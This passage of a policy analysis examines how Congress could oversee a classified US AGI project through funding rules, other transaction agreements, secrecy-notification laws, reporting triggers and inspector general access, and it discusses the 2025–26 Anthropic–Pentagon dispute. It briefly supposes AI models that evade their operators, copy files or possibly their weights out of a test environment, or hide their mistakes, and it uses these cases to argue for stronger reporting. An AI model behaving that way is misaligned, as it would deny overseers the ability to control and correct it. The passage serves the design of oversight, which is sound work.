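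That transfer used 63 percent of the combined limit on the Pentagon's main transfer powers, which implies a limit of about $6 billion. That amount would fund less than four months of the hypothetical $20 billion-a-year project, so transfers could start a large project but not sustain it.

A classified project could begin in a similar way. A Department of Defense notice for fiscal year 2026 describes a $111.5 million classified reprogramming that "includes a new start" and states that Congress had not previously rejected the action. Most members of Congress would have little chance to object to a classified AGI project at this stage because they wouldn't know about it.

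By the time the project needed billions of dollars of its own, it might already have staff, chips and a partly trained model. Supporters could then argue that stopping would waste the money already spent. To prevent this, Congress could bar any transfer or reprogramming of funds into an AGI project until a law authorized one. Congress would have to define AGI carefully, or officials could start the same work under another name.

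## What changes if the money moves through other transactions?

The rules on multiyear contracts apply only if the government signs a procurement contract. It can instead use an other transaction (OT), a binding agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement and is therefore exempt from most procurement law. The U.S.-China commission let the executive branch choose the type of agreement for an AGI project, and officials would have good reason to consider OTs first. In 2017 Congress told the defense secretary to prefer them, where appropriate, for science, technology and prototyping. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default for the Pentagon's software programs, and a month later Trump ordered the Pentagon to favor them for acquisitions generally.

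The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through other transactions in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Most of that growth came before 2022. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, found no real increase by December 2025, despite the new orders.

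An AGI project that used other transactions would still need an appropriation, but members of Congress would know less about its agreements and often hear about them later.

### Three kinds of agreement

The term "other transactions" (OTs) comes from the 1958 law that created NASA. That law let the agency sign contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". In 1989 Congress temporarily let the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new military technology, use OTs for research. Congress later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Pentagon and expanded it to cover prototypes and production. The Energy Department has OT authority under a separate law.

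The Pentagon now has three kinds of other transactions (OTs). A research OT pays for basic, applied or advanced research, ideally with both commercial and military uses. A prototype OT pays a company to build something and test whether it suits the military. A production OT buys more of a successful prototype or keeps it running.

The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines "prototype" broadly, to include a proof of concept, a new military use of commercial technology and the "demonstration of operational utility". A large training run fits this definition much better than the rules for multiyear contracts, which require a stable design. The project must be directly relevant to the Pentagon's people or equipment, so an AGI project meant mainly for science or the civilian economy might not qualify.

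### An AI agreement from start to finish

Suppose the Pentagon runs the imaginary Frontier Computing Program and plans to spend $400 million on a prototype of an AI model that can find and repair flaws in military software.

The program first has to find a company. For a standard contract, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main procurement rulebook, sets out how to advertise the work and judge the bids. For an OT, officials design their own process, and the law requires competition only "to the maximum extent practicable". They can publish an open call or go through a consortium, a group of companies and universities that work in one field. The consortium's management organization sends the request to the members. A consortium can be large (four that GAO examined had between 629 and 1,262 members each), but an AI company outside it would not get the request.

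The program must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest is to have a "nontraditional" defense contractor play a significant part. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, so a frontier AI company would probably qualify too. Another is that at least one-third of the money comes from outside the federal government, which the Harrises' plan for private investment could satisfy.

A company that loses a standard competition can protest to GAO, and the protest usually stops work on the contract until GAO decides. GAO generally does not hear protests over who won an other transaction, although it will consider whether the agency was entitled to use one. Limiting protests saves time, but Congress would lose a source of information, because a rival that understands the technology has both the knowledge and the motive to point out a bad award.

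The program and the winner then negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". The company may not need the special accounting system that many government contracts require, and the two sides can bargain over who owns the results. A standard contract gives the government default rights in the data and software it pays a company to develop, while under an OT the program gets the rights it negotiates. These could include the model's weights, the training records and access for outside testers. If the program negotiates carelessly, it could end up paying for a model that it can't run without the company.

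Once the company finishes the prototype, the Pentagon decides whether it succeeded. If it did, and if the program chose the company competitively, the program can order production without another competition, even if production wasn't in the original request. A $400 million pilot could therefore lead to a $5 billion order, and rivals that ignored the pilot because it seemed small would not get to bid on the larger order. This makes the definition of success very important. If the agreement defined it as finding a certain number of software flaws, a model that also tried to evade its operators could still pass.

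The follow-on can be very large. The Army gave Microsoft a production OT for an augmented-reality headset, worth up to $21.9 billion. It ran for ten years, twice as long as the law allows for an ordinary multiyear contract. The headset had hardware and software problems, and the Army later cut the program back. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the maximum. A large OT can thus allow the government to buy more without obliging it to, if the agreement makes later orders optional.

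### What Congress and GAO can still see

The law sets approval levels by the expected cost of an agreement, including any options to extend it.

| Agreement | Written approval | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special approval | None |
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office | None |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Agency's senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
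| Production after a prototype, over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official | When the official uses the authority |

The directors of DARPA and two other defense agencies can approve their agencies' prototype agreements at the two higher levels. Congress lowered the rank of the required approvers in December 2024. Until then, a prototype agreement above $500 million needed the approval of an under secretary of defense.

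Congress must approve the largest multiyear contracts in advance, but it gets at most a month's warning of an other transaction above $500 million. It gets no advance warning of production agreements of any size. The committees might hear nothing about the Frontier Computing Program's $400 million prototype, then learn of the $5 billion order as officials signed it. By then, any money in the first installment would be committed.

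The thresholds also apply to each agreement separately. A project could in principle spend $20 billion a year through 40 prototype agreements of $500 million each, none of which would require notice to Congress. Officials would have to show that these were separate projects, but they could argue this if each agreement covered a different model or training run.

The Space Development Agency, a military satellite agency, already works this way. GAO found that two of the agency's programs planned to deliver satellites through prototype OTs alone, with a new generation replacing the last about every five years. AI companies replace their models even faster, so an AGI project could keep building prototypes and never enter production. GAO warned that the agency's approach risks starting new work before earlier work delivers what was promised. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances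 FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that both chambers' defense bills for 2027 would close the agency.

The 2026 defense act left the thresholds unchanged and only corrected the spelling of "Undersecretary" in this part of the law, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*. MeriTalk lists no change to the thresholds in the 2027 defense bills, though negotiators could still add one.

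A prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the records of any participant. But a company is exempt if it has had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. This exempts newcomers, which OTs are meant to attract. If a company's only recent government agreements were OTs or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of records that those agreements opened to the government.

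The head of the contracting office can also waive GAO's access if it would be against the public interest, but must first explain why to Congress and GAO. Even without a waiver, the access ends three years after the last payment. The military might use an AI model, or a successor built from it, for longer than that, and a dangerous flaw might appear only after GAO's access has ended. Secrecy would also make GAO's review harder, especially in an intelligence program.

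Outsiders have even less access. For five years, the U.S. Code protects certain information about research OTs from public-records requests.

### What the Pentagon's records miss

Much of what Congress knows about OTs comes from a yearly Pentagon report on who took part, how much they received and how the projects turned out. GAO found serious mistakes in the report for fiscal year 2023. The Pentagon had listed 48 standard production contracts as the results of prototype OTs, but only seven were, and most of the others were themselves OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form they sent to military offices, and they restored it for the next year.

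This mistake matters because prototypes received $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through prototype and production OTs from fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Without reliable records of what followed, members of Congress cannot tell how many prototypes led to something the military used. GAO recommended a systematic way to track the contracts, and the Pentagon agreed. GAO's totals also leave out research OTs, so a project that began with research could spend a lot before it appeared in them.

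Even the recipients of the money can be hard to identify. About half of the prototype money went through consortia, and the federal contract database often lists the organization managing the consortium instead of the company doing the work. One such organization, Advanced Technology International, is listed as the recipient of $15.5 billion over the four years, although it passed most of that on to members. The government added fields to the database in 2022 to fix this, but 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO reviewed for 2023 and 2024 still listed the wrong recipient.

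Some consortia record each new project as a change to the original agreement, and the database automatically copies the original recipient's name into the new entry. If the Frontier Computing Program hired an AI company this way, a committee aide searching for the company might find nothing, although the official in charge of the agreement would have the name on file.

The Pentagon also can't say how well OTs attract new companies, which is their main purpose. About 94 percent of OT money, some $59 billion, went to agreements in which at least one nontraditional company played a significant part. But the Pentagon doesn't know how much of it went to those companies and how much went to the traditional contractors working beside them.

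Congress gave up one source of information about the Homeland Security Department's other transactions in 2011, when it removed a requirement for yearly GAO reports on them, according to the U.S. Code. The department's authority to use them does have an expiry date, which Congress changed in 2022 from September 2017 to September 2024.

### The 2025 agreements and the Anthropic dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced it as a prototype other transaction (OT). That summer the Pentagon also made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million, and described OpenAI's as a prototype OT. If all four were prototype OTs, each needed written approval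 from a contracting office, but none required notice to Congress. A single agreement for the combined $800 million would have required 30 days' notice to Congress.

Anthropic's terms allowed defense users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

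In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on February 24 and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The House's 2027 defense bill would renew that act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

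After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead.

Anthropic (2026) challenged two designations, made under different laws, in two courts. In August 2026 the judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain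 Risk* (2026), but found that the second law did not require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought it did.

The courts also viewed the evidence differently. The appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California judge found that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. This makes the incident weak evidence about the military version, but the appeals court only had to decide whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable.

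In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

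Whoever wins, the courts will not settle which military uses of AI should be allowed. Hegseth objected to a company holding a veto over the military. There is a good democratic argument for his view, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

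If Anthropic is right about the law, a promise to stick to lawful uses offers little protection, because the Pentagon may do whatever Congress has not prohibited. Limits in one company's agreement are also fragile. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A statutory limit would apply whichever company supplied the model, and the company and the Pentagon could not remove it by negotiation.

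This problem also exists outside OTs, because a company can put usage limits into an ordinary software license. Some of Anthropic's limits reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. Congress would therefore have to apply any limits it writes to all government use of AI, or at least to every agreement in an AGI project.

### Which gaps could Congress close without losing speed?

Limited evidence suggests that OTs save time. Space Force officials told GAO that an OT had cut two or three months from an expected five-month process for choosing companies, and Army officials said that OTs had helped them move faster on an air defense vehicle. But a background-check system that the Pentagon began with an OT in 2018 and planned to finish in 2019 was repeatedly delayed. Officials told GAO that a well-written OT cannot make up for a badly planned program.

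Of the 18 weapons programs that GAO studied, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials wanted to see more of the companies' costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. The 18 programs are not a representative sample of OTs, but they suggest that managers value the controls in standard contracts once spending grows. An AGI project might need those controls earlier, because a single training run could cost as much as a production order for weapons.

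Contracting may not be the slowest step for a secret project. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to be cleared for top secret work, many times longer than the time the Space Force saved on contracting.

Several changes would cause little delay. Congress could require 30 days' notice before any large production agreement, and officials could send the notice while still testing the prototype. Congress could also count all of an AGI project's agreements together when applying the $500 million threshold, so that splitting the work would not avoid notice. Officials could name the company doing the work in the database as soon as they signed the agreement, since they already have that information.

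GAO's access could apply to every company in the project, without the exemption for newcomers, and last as long as the government used the model. Some companies might dislike this, but a company receiving billions of dollars would have a strong reason to accept it. The clause would add no stage to the process.

Congress could also write a short list of mandatory terms. These could give the government access to the weights and training records, and require safety tests before the Pentagon declared a prototype successful. Fixed terms might speed up negotiations by giving the two sides less to argue about. The tests would take time, but a careful program would run them anyway. If the Pentagon changed a model's permitted uses, or excluded a company for refusing such a change, Congress could require it to tell the defense committees within 30 days afterward.

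Congress has put tighter limits on one kind of other transaction. A pilot program for testing new ways to build military facilities can start only two projects a year, apart from repairs, and spend no more than $300 million in total on agreements. It ends in September 2030, although projects already under way can continue. The spending cap is far too low for an AGI project's data centers, but Congress could use the same structure with higher limits.

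A second competition would delay production. If it took the five months the Space Force expected for an ordinary selection, AI companies might release new models before it ended. Congress could reserve this requirement for the largest orders, since five months is a modest delay for a ten-year agreement worth $20 billion but a long one for a $400 million pilot.

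## What would Congress be told about a classified AGI project, and how soon?

When the Pentagon notifies Congress of a large prototype agreement, the defense committees learn what the project is buying, but not what the resulting model can do. If the project is secret, other laws determine which members are told about it, and which laws apply depends mostly on the agency running the project. If the hypothetical Frontier Computing Program moved from one agency to another, the group told about it could shrink from several full committees to four people.

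### The Pentagon's secret programs

A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with tighter limits on access than ordinary secret or top secret work. Under federal law, the Pentagon can't start one until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. The committees can use that time to question officials or threaten the funding, but the program can go ahead without their approval.

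The Code also describes two yearly reports. One, due by February 1, justifies the secrecy of each new program, estimates its total cost and identifies similar programs. The other, due by March 1, covers every special access program in the budget, with a short description, the main milestones, the cost so far and the expected cost for each of the next several years. Members would get a fairly good picture of the Frontier Computing Program's spending, but the Pentagon would not have to tell them what the models could do, which tests they had failed or whether anyone had stolen the weights.

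The Pentagon may no longer have to send these reports. In 2016 Congress put both on a list of Pentagon reports whose legal requirement would end after December 31, 2021, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress did this through a separate law, so the Code's *Special access programs* section still included the duty to send the March report as of August 2026. The Pentagon can still send the reports voluntarily, but Congress would be safer writing the duty into an AGI law than relying on the old law.

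Congress did not put a similar yearly report on the same list. That report covers programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", which give extra protection to secrets that don't justify a special access program. The Pentagon could therefore have to send Congress a yearly report on a moderately restricted AI program but not on a more tightly restricted one.

The defense secretary can leave information out of the special access reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, at most 12 people counting the two appropriations subcommittees for defense. A program handled this way is called "waived". The secretary can't use this power to skip the 30-day notice, so the full committees should at least learn that the program exists. According to a summary of the U.S.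 Code, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence also can't deny these committees access to secret programs that the committees oversee.

### How the audience changes with the agency

The Congressional Research Service notes that the committees overseeing an activity depend on how it is defined and which statute authorizes it. This can matter even within one department. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, follows nearly the same rules as the Pentagon and reports to the same committees. But under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, its head can also waive the 30-day wait, case by case, and tell only the committees' leaders.

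If another part of the Energy Department ran the project, far more members would hear about it. The U.S. Code requires notice to the party leaders, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and the main government oversight committee in each chamber. Those committees would include the House science committee, which would not automatically receive the reports required under Harrigan's proposed amendment. Officials can leave sensitive details out of the yearly report, but must then give those details to the same committees.

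Intelligence agencies have their own version, called controlled access programs. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* requires an agency to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees and four party leaders before it creates one. Since December 2024, an agency has also had to give that notice before spending money on a new program. There is no waiting period, so an agency could start work the same day it sends the notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders at least twice a year, or whenever one of them asks.

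Intelligence officials must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures and significant activities they expect to begin. But officials judge what is significant, and the duty is subject to the protection of sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", so Congress may not learn more this way than from a yearly report. An official could decide that a model's unexpected skill at hacking was a research result, not an intelligence activity. Congress could remove the doubt by listing in the law the dangerous capabilities that must be reported.

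If the White House ran the project itself, the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* would probably apply. Congress passed it in 2022 for secret programs that no other rule covers, including those "established at the direction of the President". Only the Speaker, the House minority leader and the Senate's majority and minority leaders are told about these programs. Officials can't spend money on a program until they have briefed the four leaders, which is a useful safeguard, but none of the four has to sit on a committee with expertise in AI.

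| Where the project sits | Before it starts | Regular reports | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Notice, then 30 days | Yearly, but possibly voluntary since 2021 | Defense committees, or only their leaders for withheld details |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Notice, then 30 days unless its head waives them | Yearly | Defense committees, or only their leaders for withheld details |
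| Elsewhere in the Energy Department | Notice, then 30 days | Yearly | Party leaders, committees with jurisdiction and the general oversight committees |
| Intelligence agency | Notice, with no wait | Briefings twice a year and a yearly report | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders |
| White House | Notice, then 30 days, and a briefing before spending | Yearly | Four party leaders |

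A president who wanted less scrutiny could place the project in an agency that Congress oversees less closely. Congress could prevent this by specifying in the authorizing law which members receive the project's reports, whichever agency runs it.

Unlike most other agencies, an intelligence agency generally can't spend appropriated money on an activity unless Congress has specifically authorized it. The agency can move money from another authorized activity if the new one has a higher priority and meets a need such as an emergency, and if the agency has notified the committees. It can't do this for an activity that Congress has refused to fund.

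### Notice to eight leaders

Covert action means trying to influence conditions in another country while hiding the American government's role. Secretly using an AI model to disrupt a Chinese AI laboratory might qualify, but training that model in Nevada would not. The definition excludes traditional military activities, so officials might argue that the covert action rules did not apply if the armed forces carried out a similar operation.

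The president must approve each covert action in a written document called a finding. Normally, both intelligence committees receive it before the action starts. A 1980 law allows the president to tell only eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the four party leaders and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

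The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires a president who shows a finding only to eight congressional leaders to explain why in writing, and to give the other members of the intelligence committees a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either show the finding to the full committees or give the eight leaders a new explanation. In practice, a president can extend the restriction indefinitely by writing new explanations. The president can also begin a covert action without telling anyone in Congress, as long as the president informs the committees "in a timely fashion" afterward.

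Congress could apply the 180-day review to an AGI project. If only a few leaders received some information at first, the full committees would get it after six months unless the president explained why they shouldn't. Six months might be too long to wait to tell them about a dangerous capability, but it would be reasonable for the technical details of a security system.

### Would a cost overrun trigger a report?

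The Nunn-McCurdy rule requires the Pentagon to notify Congress whenever the unit cost of a major weapons program rises past set thresholds. Congress adopted the rule in the early 1980s to control rising costs. Under thresholds set in 2006, a breach is significant when the unit cost rises 15 percent above the current baseline or 30 percent above the original one. It becomes critical at 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original. The law then presumes that the program will end unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, and that it meets several other conditions.

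If the Pentagon planned to buy aircraft for $100 million each and the estimate rose to $126 million, Congress would get a report and the defense secretary would have to defend the program. The secretary can usually find grounds to do so. In 2024 the Pentagon certified the Sentinel nuclear missile program even though its estimated cost had risen 81 percent, to about $141 billion.

The rule might not cover an AGI project. It applies only to the Pentagon, and its definition of a major program excludes programs that the defense secretary considers highly sensitive and classified, as well as those on the rapid prototyping pathway. Even if an AGI project were unclassified and run as an ordinary major program, a rule about cost per unit would be hard to apply, since the project might produce only one AGI system.

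An overrun is also hard to define without a fixed design. Suppose the Frontier Computing Program budgets $10 billion for a training run, gets a disappointing model and asks for $30 billion for a larger run. Critics could call this a 200 percent overrun, while the director could say that the larger run is a second experiment and that the first finished on budget. A cost rule could also miss important developments when spending is low. If a better algorithm let the program reach a dangerous capability for a tenth of the expected cost, the rule would not flag it, because the program would be under budget.

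The rule would work better for data centers and power stations, which have designs and prices. For the rest of the project, Congress could still require a senior official to justify continuing but choose a different trigger, such as a large rise in the estimated total cost of reaching AGI or a failed safety test.

### How much could change between reports?

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates for recent models fell between these two figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated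 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and by a factor of about 1.7 (2^(3/4)) in three months. The table shows the growth between reports at three of these rates.

| Doubling time | Quarterly reports | Twice-yearly reports | Yearly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
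| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

A yearly report would also be out of date when it arrived. If it described the project as of December 31 and reached Congress on March 1, the horizon would already have grown by about 40 percent at the four-month rate. By the time the next report arrived a year later, members would be relying on information 14 months old, and the horizon would be about 11 times as long. The U.S. Code lets intelligence agencies postpone some yearly reports from February 1 to March 1 by notifying the intelligence committees. The horizon would grow another 19 percent during a month's delay.

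These figures are only a rough guide. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had already reached that point. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's horizon. A model that can work alone for a month might be less worrying than one that can work for a day but hides its mistakes. And a laboratory's progress is uneven, because much of it comes when a new model finishes training. If that happens a week after the quarterly report, Congress waits almost three months to hear about it.

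### Reports when something happens

Congress could therefore require reports on fixed dates and whenever something important happened. Hastings-Woodhouse's internal triggers, which cover growth in computing power and new capabilities, would be a good starting point. Existing secrecy laws contain several similar reporting duties, although Congress wrote none of them for AI. The deadlines below are suggestions.

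| Event | When Congress would hear | Similar existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | 30 days before | Wait before a new special access program |
| Computing power above a set limit | Before the project exceeds it | Notice of covert undertakings that use significant resources |
| Dangerous capability | Within 48 hours | Deadline for writing down an urgent covert action decision |
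| Security breach | Within 48 hours | Energy Department notice of certain security failures |
| New use or new user | 14 days before | Notice before an agency moves a capability out of a controlled access program |

The last rule in the table is unusually close to what an AGI project would need. Before handing a capability to a Pentagon special access program, an intelligence agency would normally have to tell the committees and party leaders, so a model built to analyze satellite pictures could not become part of a weapon without their knowledge. The agency can skip the advance notice for an urgent counterintelligence problem or to keep access during a reorganization.

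The Energy Department rule is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Notice to congressional committees of certain security and counterintelligence failures* covers nuclear defense programs, so the theft of an AI model from another part of the department would probably not trigger it. But the U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* gives the energy secretary a more general duty to keep the relevant committees informed.

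Event reports are weak because project officials usually decide whether a reportable event has happened. A director who would have to report a model's ability to design a pathogen has a reason to postpone the test. If Congress hears nothing, it can't tell whether the model is safe or nobody has checked. Reports on fixed dates help because officials have to submit them even when they have no event to report. Congress could require the director to state in each quarterly report that no reportable event had occurred and that the project had carried out every scheduled test. It would be easier to prove that this statement was false than to prove that officials had failed to notice something.

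Too many notices would also be a problem. If the project had to report every small rise in computing power, an important notice might arrive among 40 routine ones. Congress could set the reporting threshold high enough to produce only a few notices a year and let the committees lower it later.

### What should a report contain?

A useful quarterly report could be short. The invented entries below are for the Frontier Computing Program, which spends $20 billion a year.

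| Subject | Entry | What a member might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5.4 billion committed, $400 million over plan; $15 billion owed if Congress cancels the main contract | What did the extra money buy? |
| Computing power | Largest training run three times the size of the last one; 4 percent of all computing power used for safety research | Why did the safety share fall from 7 percent? |
| Evaluations | Model broke into three of ten test networks without help, up from none; two tests postponed | Why did training continue before those tests? |
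| Incidents | Model copied files out of its test environment; staff noticed nine days later | Could it have copied its own weights? |
| Dissents | Two of seven evaluators opposed continuing; their statements attached in full | What evidence would change their minds? |

Most of these entries are hard to interpret without comparing them to the previous report. A model that breaks into three networks is more alarming if the last one broke into none. The project should therefore use the same tests each quarter where possible, and explain the change when it replaces a test that has become too easy. It should also report how hard the evaluators tried, because a weak effort can make a capable model look harmless.

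The existing special access report would cover most of the first row and little of the others.

The evaluators' dissents may be the most valuable part of a report to Congress. Officials who summarize a disagreement tend to make it sound resolved, so the evaluators should write their own dissents and the director should not edit them. Employees of AI companies could also go to Congress directly. The secrecy agreements that contractors sign for intelligence work must state that they don't bar disclosures to Congress, and Congress could extend that rule to everyone working on an AGI project.

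The reports to Congress would not need to include the project's algorithms or the model's weights. Foreign spies would still want to read them to learn how far the project had come and where its security had failed. That risk is a good reason to keep the full text in a secure room, and perhaps to put the details of a breach in a separate annex, but a weaker reason to withhold the reports from committees that already handle nuclear and intelligence secrets.

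### What can members do with a secret?

In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on a secret surveillance program. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he couldn't consult his staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". A member who heard about an AI model in a similar briefing would have the same difficulty, and might not notice if the evaluators had left out the most important test.

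If Congress restricted a report to a few leaders, it could still let each of them bring a cleared technical adviser and keep notes in the secure room to compare one briefing with the next. The advisers would add perhaps a dozen people to a project that already employed thousands.

Committee staff could see some information without waiting for a report. In 2022 Congress ordered the Pentagon to give staff of the defense committees direct access to certain information systems, including one that tracks the reports owed to Congress. A similar arrangement could let a few cleared staff members read an AGI project's test results as they came in. They would need enough expertise to understand raw results, and the project would need to protect their credentials from theft.

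Members outside the responsible committees could also receive information. A 1991 law on missing American soldiers requires the intelligence committees to share what they receive under it with any member who asks, subject to security rules. Congress could apply the same rule to part of an AGI project's reports. Otherwise, members of the judiciary committees might have to write surveillance laws without knowing what the government's best model could do.

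A member of Congress who finds something alarming has few public options. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could describe the project on the Senate floor. But the Senate could punish the senator for revealing secrets, and officials might become less open with the committee. Demanding a closed hearing would usually work better, as would persuading the appropriators to put a limit in the classified part of the spending bill. Both require convincing colleagues who have access to the same information.

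Congress may also give a report little attention because it receives so many. It has required so many from the Pentagon that it has repeatedly ended them in bulk. A 2015 law ended, with exceptions, the reports that annual defense acts had required. The 2016 law that listed the special access reports named more than 60 provisions in the Pentagon's part of the US Code alone. Congress later acted to keep several of them, one at a time. In 2021 it ordered the Pentagon to keep studying how to improve how it assigns and delivers reports. These laws suggest that Congress asks for more reports than it can use, though they don't show how many arrive late or go unread.

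Congress could make an AGI reporting requirement harder to ignore by withholding some money until the report arrives, as it already does for secret White House programs. The Frontier Computing Program might receive $4.5 billion at the start of each quarter and the remaining $500 million only after the committees had the report. The law should withhold money for new training runs, not for guards or safety staff, so that a late report would delay the work Congress most needs to know about.

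## Could an inspector general see into a classified AI program and stay independent?

An agency's inspector general (IG) could check the project's reports to Congress and may already know the agency's secret programs, but the president can fire an IG. The president can't fire the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but GAO has much less access to intelligence work.

### What an inspector general can normally do

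After Watergate, Congress wanted independent auditors inside government departments, so it passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general (IGs) must get timely access to all agency records about the programs they oversee. Another law can limit that access only if it expressly mentions the IG, so a general secrecy rule for the Frontier Computing Program would not be enough to keep its IG out.

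An IG can issue court-enforceable subpoenas for a company's documents and data, but not for a federal agency's. If agency officials unreasonably refuse a request, the IG reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who may have ordered it.

The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* gives the Pentagon's IG the extra power to subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government. This power would be useful in an AGI project because an engineer at an AI company might have to explain why a safety test failed, even if the written report included little about it.

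Employees can complain to an IG, who may reveal their names only if that becomes unavoidable, and managers may not punish them for an honest complaint. At the CIA, the IG has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the director then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. The process can take up to three weeks, which is reasonable for a complaint about overbilling but would be a long time if a model had copied itself out of its test environment.

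The head of an agency has six months to decide how to respond to each recommendation in an IG's report, and the agency must finish the work within a year of the report. If it misses the one-year deadline, the IG reports the delay to Congress twice a year until the work is done. When an IG finds an especially serious problem, the agency's head must send the IG's report on it to Congress within seven days.

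The chair or senior minority member of several committees can also demand the full text of a contract audit with significant findings, such as more than $10 million in questionable costs, and the agency has 14 days to provide it. The minority party could use this power to examine an AGI contract even if the majority had no interest in doing so.

### Who can block an audit?

The heads of several agencies can overrule their inspectors general on national security grounds. The defense secretary can stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena that requires access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. A secret AGI project would probably fall into the last category even if it had no connection to intelligence.

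If the defense secretary blocks an audit, the Pentagon's IG must report it to the Armed Services committees and the main oversight committees within 30 days, and the secretary must give reasons within another 30. The CIA's director has a similar power but only seven days to explain using it, and the explanation goes only to the intelligence committees. The CIA's IG must also tell those committees immediately if he or she can't get an important document.

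The energy secretary's power is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the secretary keep the department's IG away from nuclear secrets, intelligence and counterintelligence. An AI model's weights don't obviously belong to any of these categories, so if the Energy Department ran the project as scientific research, its IG might see more than the Pentagon's IG would, unless the model was trained on nuclear weapons data or officials labeled the project intelligence work.

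The director of national intelligence has a separate IG for programs that the director oversees. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this IG access to any intelligence agency employee or contractor needed for the work, and bars withholding material solely because it is highly classified. But the director can stop a review to protect "vital national security interests", which would be easy to claim for a project that many people considered a race with China.

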